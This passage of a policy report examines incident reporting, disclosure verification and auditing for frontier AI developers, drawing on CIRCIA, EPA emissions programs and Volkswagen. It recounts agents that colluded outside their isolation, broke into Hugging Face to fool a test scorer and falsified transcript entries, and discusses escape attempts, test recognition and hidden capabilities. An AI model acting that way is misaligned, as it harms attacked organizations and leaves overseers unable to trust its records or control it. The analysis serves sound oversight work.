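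A second event in 2026 involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. There is no firm date for when the developer learned of the access, so we can't work out when a report would have been due, but we can still use the definitions to judge whether one would have been required. If an agent entered the portal without permission and outside its developer's control, the FRONTIER Act would probably cover it. If a user had told the agent to break in, the event would look more like misuse than loss of control, and might not count unless it caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework would probably exclude it unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. CIRCIA wouldn't require the Australian government to report anything.

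Both cases show a gap in the FRONTIER Act's incident section, which doesn't require a developer to notify the victim when its model attacks an organization. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In most incidents the victim needs the information sooner than Commerce does. Requiring developers to notify victims promptly might do more good than shortening the deadline for reporting to the government from 15 days to three.

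### When the company's own model is the problem

CIRCIA relies on outsiders to notice many of the incidents that companies fail to report. Patients know when a hospital cancels surgeries, and drivers know when gas stations run out of fuel. But if an AI agent switches off a monitor inside its developer's network, probably only a few employees will know. CISA would then have no reason to send the request that begins enforcement.

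An AI law therefore has to make incidents discoverable. Under the draft CIRCIA rule, companies would have to keep records about a reported incident for two years. AI developers should have to retain monitoring logs whether or not they have reported anything, so that an auditor can later look for incidents they missed or hid. The logs won't help with models with publicly released weights because, as Khan points out, a developer can't observe what happens to such a model once other people are running it.

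The protections also make less sense when the company filing the report may be at fault. Congress was willing to shield a hospital's report because the hospital was the victim of a crime. A developer whose AI agents attacked someone will get less sympathy, and broad immunity could let it escape punishment by reporting its own violation.

CIRCIA's narrower protection is still worth copying. If Congress applied it to AI, California's attorney general couldn't use OpenAI's incident report against the company, but he could still demand the logs and emails behind it. His case would take longer to build, but developers would have less reason to let lawyers remove useful details from a report before filing it. Congress could deny the protection to reports that were late or knowingly false. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable protection for incident reports.

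The small number of developers is mostly an advantage. Officials could meet all of them, discuss difficult cases and publish examples of what counts as a reportable incident, which CISA could never do with 316,000 organizations. But reports would be much harder to keep anonymous. If an annual summary mentioned one theft of model weights among eight companies, journalists and competitors would try to guess which company it was.

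An AI office would also need to share the reports it received. Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, federal agencies that receive reports of cyber incidents will have to pass them to CISA within 24 hours. A report of an escaped agent could then help CISA explain an attack that another company had reported. The FRONTIER Act allows access only for people with a specific need to know, so Congress should state that CISA's analysts qualify.

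CIRCIA is least useful as a template for reporting near misses. It excludes events that almost compromised a computer system, which is reasonable when companies face attempted break-ins every day. For AI, a failed escape could be one of the best warnings. If an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the developer hasn't clearly lost control, so even the FRONTIER Act might not require a report. Other developers would still want to know how the agent tried to get out.

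Aviation offers a better model for near misses. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Congress could set up a similar channel for near misses at CAISI and have developers send their mandatory reports to Commerce's enforcement staff. But a frontier developer would be easier to identify than one pilot among many thousands, so CAISI would probably have to share the technical lesson and leave out almost everything about where it came from.

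## Which disclosures can an outsider check?

An outsider can usually check whether a developer published what the law required and, with the right records, whether it ran the tests it promised. Test results are harder to confirm, because a small change in the testing method can change a model's score a lot. No outsider can prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on values as well as evidence.

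### Four kinds of claim

The costs below are rough guesses for one claim about one model.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Likely error | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary fact | The developer published its report by the release date | The report and a dated copy of the web page | The developer changed the page later | An hour or less |
| Process claim | It ran the promised test before release | Test logs, computing records, staff interviews | It tested an earlier version of the model | Several days, plus access to records |
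| Measured result | The model scored below a danger threshold | The model, the test and the original test conditions | Weak testing made the model look less capable | Weeks of specialist work, plus computing |
| Judgment | The remaining risk is acceptable | All of the above, plus expert views on attackers and safeguards | Everyone overlooked the same danger | Months, with no clear end |

Developers often combine these claims. A company that writes "we tested this model before release and it did not reach our biological-weapons threshold" makes a process claim and reports a measured result. It also implies a judgment that a model below the threshold is safe enough to release. A reviewer has to separate the three, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

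### Checking a biological-weapons claim

Suppose the developer's framework sets the threshold at 60% on a private test of laboratory troubleshooting, about what experienced biologists score. In its transparency report, the developer says its new model scored 52%, below the threshold.

A reviewer can confirm from the published report that the company published on time and used the threshold in its framework. The 52% score is harder to interpret. If the test had 200 questions, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which puts the top of the range just below the 60% threshold. If it had 50 questions, the margin would be about 14 points, and the model's true score could be above the threshold.

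In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society and drew up a checklist of what developers should report about tests like this one. It includes the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and how humans performed. Developers should also explain how they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and which results would rule a danger in or out. Some of these details could help an attacker, so the checklist allows developers to give them to an independent third party instead and publish that party's statement about them.

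The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires test results but doesn't mention the number of questions or the test conditions. The Under Secretary could probably require these details, because the bill lets the office prescribe formats for these reports.

Next, the reviewer gets the test records. They show that the company ran the test a week before release, on the version it released, so the process claim is true. But they also show that the model's safeguards were on. The model refused to answer 30 of the 200 questions, and the company counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model got 104 of the other 170 right, or 61%.

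The published score of 52% is therefore calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. If the model had answered the 30 questions it refused, it could have scored anywhere from 52% to 67%. The refusals might also matter legally, because the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a transparency report, even if every number in it is accurate.

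The reviewer then reruns the test on a version without safeguards, and the model scores 62%. This undermines the company's claim, but it doesn't prove the model is over the threshold, because the margin of error is still about seven points. A framework should include a rule, set in advance, for results this close. A cautious company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless the whole error range was below it.

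Even a rerun score of 40% would leave important questions open. The test might cover only some of the skills a weapon-maker needs. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that its chemical and biological tests focus on knowledge and experimental design and are "not comprehensive" across the abilities that could matter in practice. Further training after the test might make the model more capable. Rerunning the test also can't show whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

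### How much do developers publish now?

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to get past the first step. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

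The final average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. The drop probably overstates how much less open companies became, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers scored some companies for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gave a similar warning. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

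The results on risk matter more for a disclosure law than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat a risk test. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that companies disclose less about risks than capabilities because a bad risk score could help someone sue them, while a good capability score helps sell a model.

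Of the companies studied, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the computing used in their models' final training runs. The developers thought to use the most computing were among the least open about it. A law that applies above 10^26 operations therefore can't rely on voluntary disclosure to show who it covers.

The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before California's law took effect, so it is best read as a baseline for voluntary disclosure. It measures whether companies disclose information and doesn't check whether that information is true. Any such score also depends on what it counts and how much weight each item gets. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a similar scoring system for the documents published with models, gives safety evaluations 25% of the total and risk mitigations only 4%, so a developer could leave its safeguards out of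 those documents entirely and lose very little.

Research on voluntary commitments has the same limitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration beginning in 2023. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%, and only five companies got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. According to Wan and colleagues, 11 of the 16 had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. Those 11 may have had excellent security, but an outsider had no way to know. By the time of the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies it scored had described their measures against theft, in some cases because the researchers had asked.

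### When the company and the outsider get different results

A developer and an outside tester can honestly report very different scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. When Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, tried the released version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

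In the same month, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked about 30 places lower.

In both cases the company's test conditions produced the more impressive score, as you'd expect when a high score attracts customers. On a test of dangerous abilities, a company benefits from a low score, so a reviewer should look for weak prompts, too little computing power or safeguards left on. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards in place. Others have modified published tests without clearly explaining the changes, which makes comparison difficult even when the new test is better. OpenAI, for example, changed a test of laboratory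 protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded against an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time when they had 15 tries. If each try had the same independent chance of working, a single try would succeed only about 17% of the time, and a developer that allowed one try could honestly report that figure for the same model.

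The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A report that a model refused dangerous requests should therefore state how long the testers kept trying.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outsiders examine far more than a published report. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

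OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyze the material. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

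Outsiders who depend on a company for records also need to know whether they have all of them. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A regulator could use the same method on any developer that keeps two separate sets of records.

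The investigators still couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI also chose the dates they could investigate and could remove nonpublic information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

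The records weren't fully reliable, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind and no sign that agents had hidden anything important, but it couldn't rule that out. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

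With this access, METR could establish a good deal about what the agents did and why, but it had much less basis for judging how dangerous the model was. Its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A government would need to answer those questions before deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

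OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR didn't see that report before publication or check its claims. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on LessWrong, called METR's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR was more positive about OpenAI's cooperation but also asked for more access in future cases. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

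METR had generous access by the standards of voluntary arrangements, and its investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a week. But the investigation began after everyone knew that something had gone wrong. A reviewer of an ordinary transparency report would have to work out which records to ask for without that knowledge.

### Why a good result proves less than a bad one

If a model gives a biologist correct and useful help with a pathogen during a test, the test proves it has that ability. A failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently than it would with an ordinary user.

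The July attack shows how much a model's beliefs about a test can matter. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they tried to make their work look legitimate. They were wrong, and METR believes they could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting answers they had obtained improperly. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have overestimated the agents' ability at the assigned task. On a test where a low score is the safe result, a model that wanted to satisfy its examiners might instead hide what it can do.

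Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the test misses more dangerous models. Suppose that, before seeing any results, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon. If the model passes a test that catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never wrongly flags a harmless one, that chance falls to about 2%. If poor testing or hidden abilities mean that the test catches only six out of ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

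Nobody knows the real detection rate. Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again. It would be more useful to vary the test, retrain the model to bring out its full ability, and compare its behavior in tests with records of normal use.

### Which records should developers keep?

Test logs are the most useful records for checking a process claim, and they are cheap to store. They should identify the model version, the safeguards that were on, and every attempt and score, including those the developer didn't publish. The transparency-report section of the U.S. House of Representatives text requires developers to keep redacted information and audit reports, but not test logs. An auditor could therefore have a right to see logs that no longer exist.

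Developers should also store the logs where neither the model nor the team that ran the test can change them. They could send the government a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but it would show whether anyone later changed the log.

Computing records can show whether the logs are complete. In the biological example, if the records show five runs of the test and the developer hands over logs for two, the reviewer should ask about the other three. Computing records can also help establish whether a company crossed the 10^26 threshold, though they don't always settle it. If 20,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion operations a second, trained a model for 100 days, they performed about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed and just over 10^26 at 60%, so a reviewer who knew only the number of chips and days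 couldn't tell whether the law applied.

A bill from an outside cloud provider would be harder for a developer to alter than its own records, but many of the largest companies would have no such bill. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI trained their flagship models on their own computers.

Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which may help explain why they followed one another's instructions during the attack. Reviewers should choose whom to interview and speak to people separately, because employees may repeat the company's explanation or misremember what happened.

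Standard machine-readable reports would let software do the simplest checks, such as flagging a missing score or a test of the wrong version, and comparing this year's results with last year's. The FRONTIER Act requires this format for summaries in transparency reports, "to facilitate verification of model claims". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer-run project, already offers a standard format and a completeness score that developers can use before they publish. The developer in the biological example could get a perfect completeness score by reporting its 30 refusals, and a reviewer would then see the problem without asking for the logs. But the software would still accept the 52% if the company had made it up.

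## What do EPA's self-reported emissions programs show?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published companies' self-reported pollution figures since the late 1980s. Its record suggests that mandatory reporting can produce useful public data even when many of the numbers are rough estimates. But scientists who measured emissions directly have found some plants releasing ten or even a hundred times as much of a gas as they reported, and EPA rarely penalizes a company for getting a number wrong. The most reliable figures come from instruments in power plants' smokestacks, and AI has no equivalent instruments.

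### How a factory's figures reach the public

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under the original rules, a manufacturer with ten or more full-time employees had to report if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way (Graham and Miller, *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, 2001). EPA has since added other industries and lowered the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment. Facilities file a separate form for each chemical by 1 July, covering the previous calendar year. For 2023, 21,669 facilities reported.

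EPA's *Releases of Chemicals* counts disposal on land as a "release," along with emissions to air and water. Most releases happen during routine production rather than in accidents, and most are legal. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) sets no limit on releases, so a company can report a very large figure and still comply with the reporting law. Congress was counting on publicity to get companies to reduce their releases.

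Few factories measure what they release, because EPA doesn't require it. Many use emission factors, which are standard estimates of how much pollution a process produces. A plant that used 100,000 pounds of solvent might apply a factor of 2% and report 2,000 pounds. If 4% escaped, the plant would have reported half its true emissions, even with correct arithmetic. EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, according to ProPublica.

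EPA runs software checks on the forms it receives. EPA's January 2017 page *TRI Data Quality* says staff looked for large changes from earlier reports, identical figures for more than two years, small air releases from sites with large amounts of volatile chemicals, and figures that differed from those the company had given other EPA programs. These checks can find suspicious figures, but someone still has to determine whether they are wrong.

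EPA failed to do this at a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon. Boeing reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. EPA assumed that a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. When EPA staff asked about the figures, Boeing said they were accurate, and the agency apparently did not look into it further. ProPublica's reporters later worked out that the company had counted the chromium it bought without subtracting what stayed on the planes or in its pollution filters. They could do so because Oregon's regulators had required Boeing to show its calculations.

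The reporters also contacted the 200 facilities that appeared to create the highest cancer risks. Of the 109 that answered, 29% said their reports contained errors. The error rate for the whole inventory may be different, because facilities that had overstated their emissions were more likely to be on the list and had more reason to correct their figures.

EPA mostly penalizes companies for failing to report. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) lists the maximum fine for this as $27,500 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to roughly $71,500 by 2025. Over the program's first five years, EPA conducted more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for not reporting. ProPublica found that EPA almost never fines a company for misreporting, because it is hard to prove that an estimate is wrong when nobody measured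 the real amount. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty proving that a developer's estimate of its own risks is wrong.

### Did pollution fall as much as the reports did?

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999 for the chemicals and industries that TRI covered throughout. Most of the fall came in the first five years. EPA reported a 54% decline between 1998 and 2023.

Causes other than disclosure account for some of these reductions, although supporters often credit disclosure. Congress tightened controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. Graham and Miller found that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the total fall in releases to surface water through 1999. One mill had closed, another was running at reduced capacity because of weak demand, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA.

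Prices can also change the totals. When a major metals recycler raised its prices between 1995 and 1997, factories sent more metal to landfills instead. Land disposal of metals rose by 185 million pounds from 1995 to 1998, while shipments to recyclers fell by 169 million pounds. Most of the increase was therefore metal that factories would otherwise have recycled, not extra waste.

Changes in the rules can have the same effect. Total releases rose by 1% from 2021 to 2022, which EPA (2024) attributes to natural gas processors, many of which were reporting for the first time. The totals exclude unlisted chemicals, so a company can also lower its figures by switching to an unlisted substitute. They also count a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

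Still, at least part of the reported fall was real. Natan and Miller (1998), cited by Currie and Schmieder, audited plants that had reported large changes and found that changes in operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions. Lower production does reduce pollution, though it may have had nothing to do with disclosure. Currie and Schmieder's own results also suggest that the figures contain real information. Infant health in a county was worse in years when its factories reported larger releases, especially of chemicals known to harm development.

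### Comparing reports with measurements

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared TRI air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. They found that when companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. Monitors also pick up pollution from cars and other sources, so a mismatch doesn't identify which factory misreported.

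Their other test used only the first digit of each number. In many large data sets with values from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and under it the share of numbers that begin with a digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). People who invent numbers tend to miss this pattern. When the first digits of the monitor readings for a chemical became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' figures to do the same, but the figures for lead and nitric acid did not.

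That result suggests inaccurate reporting of those two chemicals but doesn't prove fraud, since careless rounding can also distort the digits. A clean result is even weaker evidence of accurate reporting, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every factory reported exactly half its emissions.

EPA tightened its reporting requirements for lead in 2001. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used digit tests to conclude that companies' figures became significantly more accurate afterward, and the stricter rules may have contributed.

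Direct measurements have revealed much larger errors. Lavoie and colleagues (2017) flew around three gas-fired power plants and three oil refineries, measuring methane upwind and downwind to calculate each site's emissions. The power plants emitted 21 to 120 times as much methane as they had reported, and the refineries 11 to 90 times as much. Most of the methane seemed to come from leaking equipment rather than the smokestacks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) drove a Google Street View car fitted with a methane sensor past six fertilizer plants and estimated that the industry's methane emissions were about 100 times what it had reported.

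These samples were small, but Sherwin and colleagues (2024) also found a serious gap using nearly a million aerial measurements of oil and gas sites in six regions. They estimated that methane emissions were about three times what the government's national inventory implied. Fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. Standard emission factors miss these rare, very large leaks because they are based on typical equipment. An average score on an AI safety test could similarly miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

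Emissions data for benzene, which causes cancer, have a similar problem. Oil & Gas Watch's *Refineries under reported benzene emissions by as much as 28 fold* reports a comparison of measured concentrations with those a computer model predicted from EPA's emissions data. Errors in the model could explain part of the gap, and Oil & Gas Watch's publisher, the Environmental Integrity Project, is an advocacy group. EPA does require refineries to monitor benzene along their boundaries and to look for the cause when readings are too high, so neither the company nor the regulator has to rely entirely on estimates.

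### The greenhouse gas program

EPA does more checking in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). They include industrial sites that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, and suppliers of fuels that would produce that much when burned.

A company enters its data into EPA's online system, which flags missing or implausible values before the company submits the report. EPA then compares the report with earlier years and similar facilities, and asks the company about possible errors. The company generally has 45 days to correct a substantial error or explain why the figure is right. These checks are a big improvement on accepting Boeing's one-line assurance, but they didn't catch the methane errors. If every plant in an industry uses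 the same flawed method, each report will look normal next to the others.

The program is still in force, but EPA has proposed ending most of it and has postponed the reports. In September 2025, the agency proposed permanently removing the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitters. Parts of the oil and gas industry would remain in the program but wouldn't have to report again until 2034. EPA then moved the deadline for 2025 data from March 2026 to October 2026. On 8 October, it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027 (EPA 2026).

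National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that EPA skipped the usual advance notice for this second delay. The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its online system wasn't ready. Two environmental groups sued on 22 October. The repeal was not final in early November and appears not to have been finalized by early December.

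The repeated delays show how an administration can stop collecting information without repealing the duty to report it. The greenhouse gas deadlines are in EPA's own regulations, which the agency can change. Congress wrote TRI's 1 July deadline into the statute, so EPA can't postpone it in the same way. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour incident deadline would have the same protection.

States that rely on a federal system can lose their data too. Colorado had used EPA's online system for its own greenhouse gas reports. When EPA didn't prepare the system for 2025 data, Colorado had to create its own forms to meet its October deadline. California could have the same problem if it let developers send incident reports to the federal government instead of the state, and the federal government then stopped collecting them.

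### Why power-plant data are better

In 1990 Congress set up a trading program to reduce acid rain. A power plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide it emits, and it can buy or sell allowances. A plant that underreported its emissions by a ton could keep or sell an allowance it owed, so the program needed accurate measurements from the start.

Coal plants have to install continuous emissions monitors, which measure the gas in the stack and record hourly data. Operators check the instruments every day using gas of a known concentration. At least once a year, testers put a separate set of instruments in the stack and compare the readings.

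The rules for missing data give companies a good financial reason to fix broken monitors. If a reliable monitor fails for a few hours, the plant can fill the gap with the average of the readings before and after it. As the monitor's record gets worse, the plant has to use higher substitute values. If the monitor has been working less than 80% of the time, the plant must assume the highest concentration it could emit.

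Even a stack monitor can give false readings if someone tampers with it. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared monitor readings at Chinese coal plants with NASA satellite data after China tightened its emissions limits in 2014. Monitors at the plants facing the strictest limits showed a drop in sulfur dioxide that the satellite data did not confirm.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass an official test and fail in ordinary use. American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the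 legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on real roads. In 2013 they put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had passed California regulators' laboratory tests.

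Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems, and recalled cars for a supposed fix. California tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models for sale, the company admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Outside measurements exposed the problem, but regulators needed the power to withhold approval to get an explanation. The FRONTIER Act includes no equivalent power outside an emergency.

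An AI model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volkswagen's engineers intended to cheat, but a model can pick up this behavior in training without anyone at the company wanting it. So a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods might not apply to a developer that honestly reports a misleading result. Congress could require developers to test whether their models recognize evaluations and to publish the results.

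On-road testing is harder to copy for AI. The engineers could obtain ordinary cars and drive them wherever they liked. An outsider can buy access to a released AI model, but can't see how it behaves for millions of other users, and can't use models the developer hasn't released. The closest substitute would be to let an independent reviewer examine a random sample of records from normal use, with personal details removed.

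### What would work for AI?

Standard methods would help even without a good measure of risk. Pounds released are a poor measure of danger, but they let people compare factories. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that ranked local polluters using TRI and other public data. The head of the chemical industry's trade association responded almost immediately, warning members that they would have to make further cuts. Nobody could build a similar site from AI transparency reports if each developer chose its own tests.

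AI risk can't be measured in pounds, as chemical releases are, so an administrator should begin with things that companies can count in the same way, such as how often agents left their authorized environment and what share of agents' activity the company monitored. The administrator should also define the categories carefully. TRI's reporting form combines hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, with a type of chromium that doesn't, and this has confused the public and EPA for years. A single total for "security incidents" could similarly combine a harmless glitch with an agent's escape.

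The nearest thing to a stack monitor would be an automatic log of computing use and agents' actions that the people running the models can't edit. It would record activity rather than danger, so it couldn't show that a model was safe. But Congress could still copy the missing-data rule by requiring a developer that lost a week of monitoring logs to treat that week as a reportable incident until it showed otherwise. Companies would then have less to gain from turning off a monitor.

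A disclosure standard could also give outsiders a formal way to trigger an investigation. Under a 2024 EPA rule, qualified third parties can report methane leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour, and the site's operator must investigate and report back to EPA. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Biden-Era Oil and Natural Gas Clean Air*, EPA proposed in October 2026 to abolish this program. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to respond when an approved tester finds a dangerous ability that the developer denied in its transparency report. The rule would work only for models that outsiders can access.

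Automated checks are inexpensive but would have to work differently for AI developers. Digit tests need a lot of numbers. If eight developers each reported ten suitable figures, about 24 of the 80 should begin with 1, but anything from 16 to 32 would be consistent with chance. Test scores aren't suitable anyway, because they run only from 0% to 100%. A better use of software would be to compare each developer's transparency reports with its confidential summaries and audit results. When the software found a contradiction, the office should demand the underlying records, as Oregon did with Boeing, rather than ask the company to confirm what it had reported.

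Random audits are easier with so few developers. EPA can't inspect all of the more than 21,000 reporting facilities every year, but an AI office could have every large developer audited and choose at random which claims to check. Suppose a developer made 50 checkable claims in a year and an auditor examined ten at random. If five of the 50 were false, the auditor would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one. If only one was false, the chance would be 20%. In Minnesota, companies that illegally failed to file TRI reports tended to be small polluters, so their absence barely changed the totals. But a single false claim by an AI developer might concern the most dangerous model in the country. Auditors should therefore check the claims about the gravest risks every year and select randomly from the rest.

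## Can auditors paid by developers be trusted?

Auditors chosen and paid by developers deserve only limited trust unless someone else regularly repeats part of their work. The FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on them, because the Under Secretary could not subpoena records or test models. Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors report more accurately when someone else chooses them, pays them or checks their work. But these arrangements would be harder to set up with eight AI developers than with hundreds of factories.

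### Two checks that answer different questions

Very large developers would need both a compliance audit and an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO). The two can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a company promises to spend two days testing whether each new model can help with pathogens, and does so. It would pass the audit because it kept its promise, but an IVO could still conclude that two days is too short to find the danger.

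The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives treats the two kinds of checker quite differently.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get one | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Only an organization with a federal license |
| How often | Yearly | At least every six months, with monitoring in between |
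| Limits the developer may set | It can ban copying and note-taking, or require work on its premises | Only "narrowly tailored" security and confidentiality rules |
| Lawsuits against the checker over a catastrophe | Ordinary law applies | Almost none allowed |

An accounting firm with some technical help could probably do a compliance audit, since much of the work is comparing the company's promises with its records. The auditor must describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls.

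The IVO's job is much harder because it must judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone kill a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. If the developer persuades the IVO that the model will also speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives, the model could pass, though many people would refuse that gamble. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about such a case, so officials would struggle to tell a lenient IVO from a reasonable one.

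### From application to published summary

An organization that wants to become an IVO must send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan must describe the organization's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will decide on corrections and check that the developer makes them. The organization can qualify only if the Under Secretary finds every part of the plan adequate and the organization independent of the AI industry.

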